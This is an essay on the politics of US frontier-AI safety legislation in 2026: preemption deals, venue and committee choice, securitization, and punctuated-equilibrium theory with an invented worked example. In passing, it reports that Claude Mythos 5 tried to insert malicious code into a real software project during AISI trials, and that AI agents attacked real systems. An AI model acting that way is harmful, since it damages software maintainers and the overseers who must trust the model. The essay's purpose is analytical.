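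This could be a victory for a parents' organisation that had campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act for years, since a national law would cover children in states that had done nothing. But none of the three measures is aimed at the dangers that frontier audits address. A developer could verify every user's age and remove every unauthorised copy of a singer's voice, and still release a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. A three-year block on all state AI regulation would also weaken existing protection against catastrophe, because it would suspend the laws in California, New York and Illinois that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

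The White House's wider plan for AI legislation separates the two subjects in a similar way. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the plan would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers but stop them from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development is an interstate matter with consequences for national security. Frontier safety laws regulate developers, so they are among the laws states would lose. The FRONTIER Act divides state authority along much the same line, but it replaces the displaced state rules with federal audits, incident reports and emergency powers. Checking only whether a bill spares child-protection laws would miss this difference.

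This offer strengthens the case for the broad alliance. Leicht presents the alliance mainly as a way to keep safety groups from making a deal, but it may also keep child-safety groups from making one at the safety groups' expense, as in the second bill of the three-group example. A safety group that had accepted preemption in June in exchange for audits could hardly have asked parents a week later to reject a deal that traded preemption for the Kids Online Safety Act.

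Neither the July FRONTIER Act nor the November SAFE AI outline uses child safety as a bargaining chip. The FRONTIER Act spares state laws protecting minors, and the SAFE AI outline lets states go further than federal law. The conditions for the White House's bargain will remain in January, when Democrats take over both houses. Trump can veto a bill that leaves state laws alone, and child safety is still one of the easiest issues for winning votes from both parties. The House Democrats' AI commission will also have a say. Ted Lieu, one of its leaders, promised in June to give Hakeem Jeffries a framework by the end of the year.

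## How the choice of committee, agency or level of government changes a measure

A framework like the one Lieu promised usually has to pass through a committee to become law, and an agency then has to carry it out. Each has its own responsibilities and habits, so the same proposal can become quite different laws depending on where it goes. Advocates therefore look for the institution most likely to give them what they want, which political scientists call venue shopping. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made venue shopping central to their account of policy change in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993).

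### From frame to venue to policy

The process begins when a frame gives an institution a claim to an issue. The Senate's parliamentarian normally sends a bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, so drafters can influence where it goes by how they word it. A bill about the safety of commercial AI products will probably go to the Commerce Committee. If the drafters describe the same models as military assets that a foreign power could steal, the Armed Services Committee has a better claim. The political scientist David King argued in *Turf Wars* (1997) that committees also expand their jurisdiction by taking bills on ambiguous subjects and later citing them as precedents. The first few referrals on a new subject like AI may therefore affect which committees handle it for years.

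A venue's mission and usual tools shape the measure. Committee members prefer tools their staff understand and agencies they already oversee. In 2023 six members of the Commerce Committee introduced a bill that combined support for innovation with transparency and accountability for higher-risk uses of AI, according to *Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), from Senator Luján's office. The Banking Committee, whose responsibilities include export controls, approached AI differently at a hearing in June 2026. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked about advanced chips reaching China and the risks to the American economy, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

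Finally, the policy reinforces the frame. Suppose Congress tells a defence agency to record every foreign attempt to steal an AI model. The agency's annual report will be full of these attempts, and the committee that reads it will probably pay for more counterintelligence. Nobody has counted the cases in which a model misbehaved without any foreign help, so they still look rare.

Moving an issue to another venue can break this loop, as it did for American nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones wrote in 1991 that a change of venue "can lead to dramatic reversals in policy outcomes" (quoted in the blog post *Subsystem collapse*).

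### How advocates actually choose

Advocates can be less calculating than this account suggests. In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, Pralle (2003) studied Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad. Pralle supports the general theory but found that groups also experiment, trying a venue without knowing much about their chances there. They choose venues partly to suit their own needs and identity as organisations, and sometimes move because their understanding of the problem has changed.

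All of this could easily happen with AI. A society of computer scientists may stay on a technical standards body because its members are comfortable there, even if it could achieve more through a state legislature. A group that recruits through street protests would struggle to keep its members if it spent the year answering agency consultations. Another group might start with a consumer agency, conclude that the worst dangers arise inside laboratories before any product is on sale, and then seek an authority that can inspect laboratories. An observer could mistake that last move for a tactic, but the group would have made it because its view of the risk had changed.

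Pralle adds that these influences affect how often groups change venue, and therefore how fast policy changes. A group loyal to one venue may stay there long after it stops getting results.

### Choosing a policy area

Advocates can also choose which policy area an issue belongs to, which Jacobson and colleagues describe as subsystem shopping. This choice is separate from the choice of venue because one institution may deal with several policy areas. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, deals with aviation, consumer products and telecommunications. An AI bill sent there can end up with experts from any of these three areas, who have different ideas about what a safety rule looks like.

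In an interview in November 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, borrowed ideas for AI policy from two subsystems, product safety and arms control. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026), he compared safety tests for AI models to inspections of new cars and aircraft. He also wanted an agreement with China and Russia modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The product safety approach would probably involve engineers, published standards and a certificate for each model, while arms control would probably involve diplomats, intelligence agencies and limits on what a country may possess. Both could reduce catastrophic risk, but aircraft inspectors have no experience of verifying a treaty, and arms control officials seldom have to approve a new product every few weeks.

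### Whether AI has a settled subsystem

Venue shopping of either kind is easier before anyone has established control of the subject. Lemke, Trein and Varone examined whether AI in Germany was still at that stage between November 2017 and November 2019, the year before and the year after the government adopted its national AI strategy. They reasoned that people in a mature policy subsystem discuss the same problems and remedies in every venue, while people in a new one promote different problems and remedies in different venues.

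The researchers compared newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation on the strategy. They read 281 articles, sampled at random from 2,865 in two national newspapers, along with 356 contributions by members of parliament and 818 comments from the consultation. They coded 1,035 statements from these texts, recording who was speaking, which of 21 policy issues the speaker connected with AI, and which of five types of policy instrument the speaker mentioned.

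They then drew a network for each venue, linking an issue to an instrument whenever a speaker mentioned both. The link was stronger the more often this happened. An issue or instrument with many strong links had high degree centrality, which the researchers took as a measure of its importance in the debate. To judge how far the venues agreed, they compared the highest scorers and the pattern of links.

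The venues agreed fairly well about the issues. Technology, domestic commerce and education ranked high in all three, although civil rights and health were more prominent in the newspapers. They agreed much less about what to do:

| Venue | Most central instruments |
|---|---|
| Newspapers | Action by private bodies; regulation |
| Government consultation | Information and education; regulation |
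| Parliament | Investment and incentives; information and education |

After the government adopted its strategy, regulation became more prominent in both parliament and the newspapers, which brought the two closer together. Lemke and colleagues describe this as tentative evidence that a subsystem was forming, but still place German AI policy nearer the new end of the scale.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the venue, because different people spoke in each one. Newspapers also make no binding decisions. A second coder checked the first one's work, but there was no measure of how often two people coding independently would have agreed. The data end three years before ChatGPT's release. Still, the main result fits the theory of venue shopping, since people who named similar problems preferred different remedies in different venues.

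Lemke and colleagues also leave open whether AI will ever have its own subsystem. Health officials might instead deal with medical AI, labour officials with AI at work, and so on. That would be awkward for catastrophic-risk measures, because a general-purpose model that can both help design a pathogen and hack a power station doesn't belong to any one sector.

### One reporting duty in four venues

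Suppose a draft bill says only that developers must report dangerous behaviour by their AI models to a public authority when they learn of it. Someone still has to decide which developers this covers, what counts as dangerous, who may read the reports, and what happens to a company that fails to report. The answers below are inferences from what each kind of venue usually does.

A commerce committee would probably write a rule for companies that sell AI across state lines, and exempt small ones to avoid discouraging new businesses. Reports would go to the Commerce Department, which would protect trade secrets and might publish summaries. Companies that broke the rule would pay civil fines. The most likely gap is a model that a company uses internally but has not yet put on the market. This gap is avoidable, since the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, covers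 internal use, though its sponsors wrote that text before the committee could change it.

An armed services committee can act through defence contracts. The Pentagon already requires contractors to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours, and the committee could add dangerous AI behaviour to the list. The reports would be confidential and sometimes classified. A company that hid an incident could lose its contract, which would be a serious threat mainly to firms that depend on the military. Developers without defence contracts would have no duty to report.

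The committee might also understand danger differently. *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (March 2026), from Senator Warner's office, described a dispute in which the Defense Department had demanded to use Anthropic's systems without restrictions, including for surveillance of Americans. The administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A department that sees such restrictions as a risk may consider a model dangerous if it refuses an order.

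The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, acts against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A bill from Senators Ben Ray Luján and Peter Welch would make it such a practice for an online platform to train AI on people's personal data without their consent, and the FTC would enforce the rule (*Luján, Welch Introduce Bill to Require Online Platforms Receive Consumers' Consent*, Senator Luján's office). A reporting duty modeled on this bill would apply to companies that serve consumers, and would probably make them notify affected customers as well as the agency. It would work well for a chatbot that had misled thousands of users, but a near miss in a laboratory that involved no customers and injured no one would probably go unreported.

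A state legislature can regulate developers that do business in the state, and it usually has the attorney general enforce its laws. State open-records laws might make developers' incident reports public unless the legislature exempts them. California's 2025 law on frontier developers exempts these reports, which go to the state's emergency services office. A state cannot demand classified evidence from the federal government, and Congress can override a state's law.

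| Venue | Companies covered | Who sees the reports | Enforcement | Likely omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce committee | Larger commercial developers | Commerce Department; perhaps public summaries | Civil fines | Models not yet on the market |
| Armed services committee | Defence contractors | Military officials | Loss of contracts | Developers without defence contracts |
| Consumer-protection agency | Companies serving consumers | Agency and affected customers | Orders and fines | Near misses that injure no customer |
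| State legislature | Developers active in the state | State officials; the public unless exempted | Lawsuits by the attorney general | Federal and classified uses |

These versions might not cover the incident in AISI's trials, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The commerce version would apply only if Anthropic had to report behaviour that somebody else discovered. The contract clause would apply only if the Pentagon used the model and had asked about incidents elsewhere. The consumer version would probably not apply, because the maintainer who refused the code was not Anthropic's customer and suffered no known harm. A California law could apply to Anthropic, which has its headquarters there, if the law counted failed attempts as incidents.

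A determined sponsor can close any of these gaps with an amendment. But the sponsor has to persuade committee members to go beyond their usual business, and may also need the support of a second committee if the amendment falls partly under its jurisdiction.

### The Senate's dispute over a new committee

Some senators want to create a committee for AI rather than choose among the existing ones. In September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported doubts that senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. On the same day, Luján called for a bipartisan select committee, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

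Senator Gallego made a similar proposal that month, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that an industrywide rush to build self-improving AI could destroy humanity. According to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, the committee would have subpoena power and would recommend legislation. In November, Gallego told The Phoenix Focal that a single select committee could write laws within six months. That is a larger role than recommending legislation, because a select committee can send bills to the full Senate only if the resolution creating it grants that power.

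John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea during the contest for majority leader. In a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen dated 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he suggested a select committee to "complement" the existing ones and keep constant attention on AI. He also expected it to help establish Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, an aim that could make Republicans harder to recruit. Van Hollen replied with his plan for a joint committee of both chambers. Giella reports that Van Hollen would also strengthen the existing committees' oversight of AI and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995.

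Senate Democrats were still debating the best route in late November, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Democrats due to take over the existing committees in January would have reason to object to a new one, since it could take from them part of a subject voters now care about. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs.

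Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, is among those in line for a chair. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the six principles she published in October for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the federal government's proposed role in testing. In Kingdon's terms, Cantwell has a partly finished proposal and an existing committee to take it up, while supporters of a select committee would first have to hire staff.

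Agenda-setting theory still provides some reasons to create the new committee. A legislature can handle many issues at once only by giving them to specialists, so a permanent AI staff would let the Senate keep its attention on AI after news coverage declined. The committee would choose its own witnesses and might rely less on the industry executives who were prominent at the 2023 hearings. It could also consider a model's commercial, military and consumer uses together, and notice a danger that each older committee regarded as another committee's responsibility.

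The committee would do little to secure the 60 Senate votes and the president's signature that a bill normally needs. If the committee could only make recommendations, the bill would go to Commerce or another standing committee, which could rewrite it in its usual way. Subpoena power would add less than it seems to, because Democrats will control the existing committees' subpoenas from 3 January, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Their tracker already groups lawmakers' announced inquiries under ten headings, from data centers to Nvidia and chips.

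A committee on AI would not necessarily focus on catastrophic risk, either. Gallego's office introduced the proposal with warnings about human extinction, but the proposal's list of required subjects covers national security, workers, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy. It also includes a request for safeguards that keep the United States in the lead. Loss of control over AI does not appear by name. With so many subjects, frontier testing could lose out to better-prepared proposals, as it did in the invented scores for a broad problem.

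### The annual defence bill

Advocates who cannot get a bill through a committee often try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the American military. A measure on almost any subject has a better chance of passing as part of this act than alone, because Congress has passed one every year since 1961, while the great majority of bills never get a vote. Members do not like to oppose the act because it covers soldiers' pay and weapons programmes, and presidents rarely veto it.

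A measure attached to the annual defence bill may become law even if the president vetoes the bill. The bill for 2021 contained the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinated federal AI research and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a framework for managing AI risks. President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to the Act, and Congress overrode the veto, the only one it overrode in his first term.

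To get into the annual defence bill, an unrelated measure usually needs the consent of the leaders of the armed services committees, the committees that would normally handle it, and party leaders in both chambers. This favours cheap, uncontroversial provisions that can be linked to security, such as studies, commissions and instructions to the Pentagon. The 2018 bill created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the one passed in December 2025 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The AI Initiative Act, a civilian measure, also became law through a defence bill, but it imposed no duties on developers. When House Republican leaders tried to use the bill in late 2025 to preempt state AI laws, opponents in both parties kept the clause out. Chip export controls are among the measures under discussion for this year's bill.

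A catastrophic-risk measure that follows this route will probably cover what the Pentagon buys. For example, Congress might require independent tests of any frontier model before the military uses it. That would help if developers sold the same model to the public and fixed what the testers found. It would not cover a company that refused military contracts, and the testers might concentrate on reliability in combat rather than catastrophic risk.

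### Treating AI as a threat

People who want a proposal included in the defence bill benefit from describing it as a matter of security. Scholars of international relations have studied the effects of such descriptions since the 1990s, especially Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in *Security* (1998). In their theory, somebody securitizes an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, whether or not the threat is real, the government can justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy or ignoring its usual procedures.

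Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American documents and statements from government, technical organisations and the press. They distinguished two ways of talking about security. People using threat-based language name an adversary and demand urgent, exceptional action. People using risk-based language describe dangers that may not come from a single actor and recommend precautions, monitoring and regulation. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people weigh an issue against other goals.

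One study compared how often certain themes appeared in two official texts. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report also referred to China 696 times.

This fits the idea that a venue's mission shapes its language, since Congress created the commission to study national security. But the texts also come from different years and presidencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells noticed that most of the threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term, and they could not tell whether the venue or the period explained the language. Their figures also measure only the documents' wording, and a government that talks about adversaries may still adopt sensible tests.

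Many catastrophic-risk measures don't require a government to securitize AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Biden's executive order made developers report on the training and testing of powerful models, much as regulators require reports from drug makers and airlines. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of ability. By the same reasoning, incident reporting would not be hard to obtain through ordinary politics, but limits on development would be.

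The case for securitization is that a country can make others safer while protecting itself. If the United States, for its own defence, required developers to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, the rest of the world would benefit too. It might also want better protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to keep them from China, and that protection would also keep them from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a national government can act sooner than a group of governments. In their example, states gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security and only later negotiated a treaty against such weapons. The precedent is less comforting than they suggest, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept a very large programme.

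The main worry about the language of national security is rivalry. If officials see China as the threat, the obvious response is to build more powerful AI first, which leaves less time for caution. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI. Advocates who use the language of national security to get dangerous models tested would hardly want such a programme, but the same language can also justify it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention an extreme case in which a country attacks a rival's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead. They conclude that governments should generally prefer the language of risk.

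In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues objected to what they called opaque standards for judging the national security risk of new models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, says basic questions remained about how the administration's voluntary review of models before release would work. If officials keep the standards secret, outside researchers cannot tell whether the reviewers look for loss of control or only for uses that would help an enemy.

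The White House has since appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to chair its AI task force. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican who leads the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked Clayton and the White House science adviser for a comprehensive approach to AI safety as well as to cyberattacks. The letter brought together a commerce venue and a defence venue without a new committee, but the senators could only request action.

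## Why policy stays still and then changes in bursts

A letter from two senators usually leads to a small adjustment or nothing. But governments sometimes defend a policy for decades and then overturn it within a few years. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they borrowed from evolutionary biology, and argued that the same institutions cause both the long periods of stability and the sudden changes.

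Policy stays still partly because of limited attention, since Congress and the president can take up only a few issues at once. Another cause is institutional friction, the effort it takes to get a decision through the rules. A federal AI law has to get through committee, both chambers and the White House, and opponents can stop it at any of these points.

During quiet periods, a policy subsystem can become a policy monopoly, in which one set of institutions and interests controls an issue, and a popular image of the issue justifies that control. Its members answer complaints with small concessions, so outsiders have little reason to get involved. Baumgartner and colleagues call this process negative feedback and compare it to a thermostat that keeps a room at a constant temperature.

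In positive feedback, one change makes the next more likely. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of American crime policy in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Crime was rising too. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues cannot say which kind of attention came first, because each increased the others. Coverage, concern and hearings later stopped moving together, and crime policy went back to the specialists.

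### American nuclear power

In the mid-1950s, many Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, they thought it was dangerous and its promoters were somehow devious. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book on agendas, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) use this reversal to show how a powerful industry can lose control of the policy that governs it.

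Congress had built institutions that suited nuclear power's early image of progress and expertise. The Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1946, had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. A single joint committee of both chambers handled nearly all nuclear legislation, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents. Most people who understood reactors worked for the commission, its contractors or the utilities. Critics outside this group had little standing as experts and nowhere to take their objections.

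In the 1960s, some of the commission's own scientists began to question its assurances about radiation and reactor safety, and local groups fought new plants at licensing hearings. Baumgartner and Jones traced the change in nuclear power's public image through decades of magazine and newspaper coverage, which turned from mostly favourable to mostly critical around the end of the 1960s.

New venues opened at about the same time. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to weigh environmental damage when it licensed reactors. Other congressional committees began holding their own hearings. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave the regulatory half to a new agency, and in 1977 it abolished the joint committee. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about thirty years.

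Most of this happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so a single dramatic event cannot explain it. Critical coverage gave politicians a reason to hold hearings, and the hearings produced more critical coverage. Stricter rules raised costs, which made investors doubtful too. Baumgartner and Jones called the result subsystem collapse. The blog post *Subsystem collapse* quotes a definition of the term, under which interests unsympathetic to an industry gain a real say in its policy.

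Economists can explain the cancelled reactors differently. After the oil shock of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly and interest rates rose, while reactors were costing far more than their builders had promised. Utilities might have cancelled many of them even if the public had still supported nuclear power. But slow demand does not explain why Congress broke up the commission or abolished a committee that had served the industry for thirty years. Baumgartner and Jones's account therefore explains the changes in institutions better than it explains the cancelled reactors.

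### A model of friction

An older theory, incrementalism, held that this year's policy is last year's plus a small adjustment. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, objected that this leaves out what happens to problems the adjustment doesn't address. In their model, pressure from those problems builds until it forces a response.

Let Sₜ be the new pressure on a government in year t, such as fresh incidents or a campaign. It is negative if the problem eases. Let Uₜ₋₁ be the pressure left unanswered from earlier years. Total pressure is then:

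Pₜ = Sₜ + Uₜ₋₁

The response Rₜ depends on whether total pressure passes a threshold, C:

Rₜ = βPₜ if Pₜ > C

Rₜ = λβPₜ if Pₜ ≤ C

Here β is the strength of the government's reaction, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that reaction that gets through despite the friction. If λ is 0, the government does nothing below the threshold, and if λ is 1, there is no friction.

Take an invented case with C = 5, λ = 0 and β = 1.

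| Year | New pressure | Total pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The government acts only in year 6, although the new pressure that year is half of what it ignored in year 4. A journalist looking for the cause in the events of year 6 would find nothing remarkable. Over the eight years, the responses and the new pressures each add up to 6, but the entire response comes in year 6.

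If half of the reaction gets through each year (λ = 0.5), total pressure never gets much above 3 and the burst never comes. People who want strong AI rules may worry that a series of mild reporting laws could likewise use up the pressure that would otherwise have produced a licensing law. Representative Flowers made a similar complaint about the Illinois hiring law. But the model assumes that a half-response solves half the problem. If a mild law only looks like a solution, the danger keeps growing while the political pressure falls.

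Jones and Baumgartner ran their version of the model for a million periods with random signals. Whenever friction was appreciable, the model produced many tiny responses, few moderate ones and some enormous ones. Changes in actual American budgets followed an even more extreme pattern. They think this is because the model includes friction but not positive feedback, which caused much of the change in the nuclear case.

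The model also makes the response equal to the accumulated pressure, but officials often don't know how large a response should be. In lecture slides, Baumgartner mentions that a member of Congress proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by $1.5 billion after a scandal over pornography there, and asks why the figure was in billions rather than millions.

### Measuring the bursts

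Kurtosis is a statistic that is high when most changes are close to the average and a few are very far from it. To calculate it, subtract the mean from each change, divide by the standard deviation, raise the result to the fourth power, and average over all the changes:

K = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

The fourth power gives rare large changes a lot of weight. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. In the invented series, the new pressures have a kurtosis of about 2.5 and the responses about 6.1. Eight numbers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how friction can turn ordinary pressures into a burst.

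Limited attention can have the same effect without any friction. Jones and Baumgartner generated five random indicators of a problem and added them with equal weights. The totals had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost the same as a bell curve's. They then gave one indicator 80% of the weight and the other four 5% each, like an official who pays attention mostly to one indicator. Kurtosis rose to 5.65. Officials can also switch suddenly to an indicator they have been ignoring. American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but they treated it as unimportant until photographs of the abuse of prisoners became public.

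If governments responded in proportion to their problems, policy changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Thousands of mostly unrelated problems get better or worse each year, and the sum of many independent changes tends towards that shape. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, tested this against decades of records from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Their measures included L-kurtosis, which, like ordinary kurtosis, indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are, but is less affected by single extreme values.

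| American series | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 3 | 0.12 |
| House hearings | 26.9 | 0.33 |
| Senate hearings | 34.2 | 0.27 |
| Laws | 21.0 | 0.25 |
| Spending authority, 62 budget categories | 66.5 | 0.48 |
| Total annual federal spending | 56.0 | 0.54 |

Every series is much burstier than a bell curve would predict, and the budget series are the burstiest. Baumgartner and colleagues had expected this of budgets, because so many people have to agree on them. They had also expected laws to be burstier than hearings, since a law needs majorities in both chambers and a hearing needs little more than a willing committee chair. But laws were less bursty than hearings on both measures. One possible reason is that they counted laws by topic, so a minor law counted as much as a historic one.

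Wars and depressions could also have produced the extreme budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues cite an earlier study of French spending since 1820, in which the bursts remained almost as strong after the researchers excluded the years of war and occupation.

### Enthusiasm, alarm and what they leave behind

Baumgartner and Jones distinguish waves of enthusiasm from waves of criticism. During a wave of enthusiasm, people are excited about a technology or confident that government can solve a problem, and Congress creates agencies, budgets and friendly committees. During a wave of criticism, opponents draw in outsiders and break up such arrangements. Pesticides went through both. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture persuaded the government that it could eradicate the fire ant, and aircraft sprayed nearly all of the South. Two decades later, the public associated pesticides with cancer and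 toxic waste.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public attention to a single issue rises and falls. At first conditions may be bad, but only experts and a few interest groups care. Then something dramatic alarms the public, which is confident at this stage that the problem can be solved. Gradually people realise how much a solution would cost and which of their own habits or profits it would threaten. Interest declines, another issue takes over, and the old one regains attention only occasionally.

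Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if most people did not suffer from the problem, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its cause, and the problem was not exciting enough to hold an audience. Catastrophic risk from AI meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because AI models keep improving and new incidents may renew public interest before it fades.

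Downs added that agencies and programmes created during the excitement often outlive it. Baumgartner and colleagues found supporting evidence in the records they studied, where governments cut their attention to an issue less abruptly than they raised it. A testing institute can therefore keep working for years after newspapers lose interest in AI, even if it is badly designed. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, lasted almost three decades although it had to promote the industry it regulated.

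### The surge of 2022 to 2024

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the British government planned to have existing regulators supervise uses of AI with a light touch. It published a white paper along those lines in March 2023. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first international AI Safety Summit and said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the government also renamed its AI taskforce after "frontier AI". It then set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

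Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes this change of approach to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The timing supports this explanation, because Britain had the same institutions and governing party in June as in March. But Sunak also wanted a bigger role for Britain in the world, and a summit would have served that aim whatever he thought about extinction. The surge was also partly a wave of enthusiasm for British leadership in a new field.

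After the change of image, Britain monitored frontier AI and hosted a conference about it but, unlike the European Union, did not regulate its development. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* came out. In September 2024, *The UK's AI Policy Pivot*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that Labour was turning from safety to the adoption of AI at home. Three months later, Leicht thought Labour was mostly keeping the previous government's safety commitments. Both may have been right, since ministers can lose interest in AI safety and still fund the institute that works on it.

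Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, treated the whole period as a policy window and concluded that it had been too small for the ambitions of safety advocates. California's SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organised opposition. President Biden's executive order was at risk of being revoked, and President Trump revoked it the next month. The EU had passed its AI Act, but had used up much political goodwill in doing so.

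In Leicht's view, advocates had tried to regulate AI abilities that did not yet exist. They needed vivid scenarios to justify strict rules, and politicians remembered the scenarios but forgot the caveats. When early evidence suggested that current models gave little help with making pathogens, advocates who had stressed that danger lost credibility. Rules against future harms also impose paperwork at once, while the benefits come later if at all. Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on building and protecting the safety institutes, which had gained expertise and respect with much less opposition. When the next policy window opened, recommendations from an established government body would be influential.

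Leicht's advice assumes, as he states, that AI would become dangerous gradually, with warnings along the way. Someone who expected the danger to come suddenly would have had good reason to push for binding rules while people were paying attention.

Events since then support Leicht's view of the institutes. AISI and CAISI both survived a change of government, though under new names. His view of the early push for regulation looks too gloomy, because SB 1047 failed during one surge but helped to supply the text for the next. A year after its veto, California passed a milder law on frontier developers, and Bullock found that law's wording in the federal draft of June 2026.

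### The surge of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Other current and former employees of the two companies spoke out, and public attention to AI risk rose sharply.

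A resignation seems a small cause for such a large reaction. The summer had already brought the export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5, AISI's incident and other cases of AI agents attacking real systems, none of which had led Congress to act. This resembles year 6 of the invented series, in which a modest signal arrives after a long build-up. However, the resemblance is easy to see in hindsight, and nobody had measured the pressure beforehand. Coxon's position may also have mattered, because a warning from inside a leading company is harder to dismiss as ignorance.

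Within days, legislators revived several older proposals. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. The bill, which they had introduced a year earlier, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor advanced AI. In their letter, the senators cited the recent attacks by AI agents and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" that would let a person turn off an AI system. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act campaigned for it again.

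Three other senators were negotiating a new bill: Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have, and they had not published the bill's text.

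Cruz had cancelled an earlier committee session on AI legislation, before the August recess, to concentrate on child safety. Child safety has helped advocates win support for AI rules elsewhere, but in this case it competed with catastrophic risk for one committee's time.

The surge met resistance from the people who controlled the timetable. Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act before a recess that would last until after the election. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". The Senate talks also stalled.

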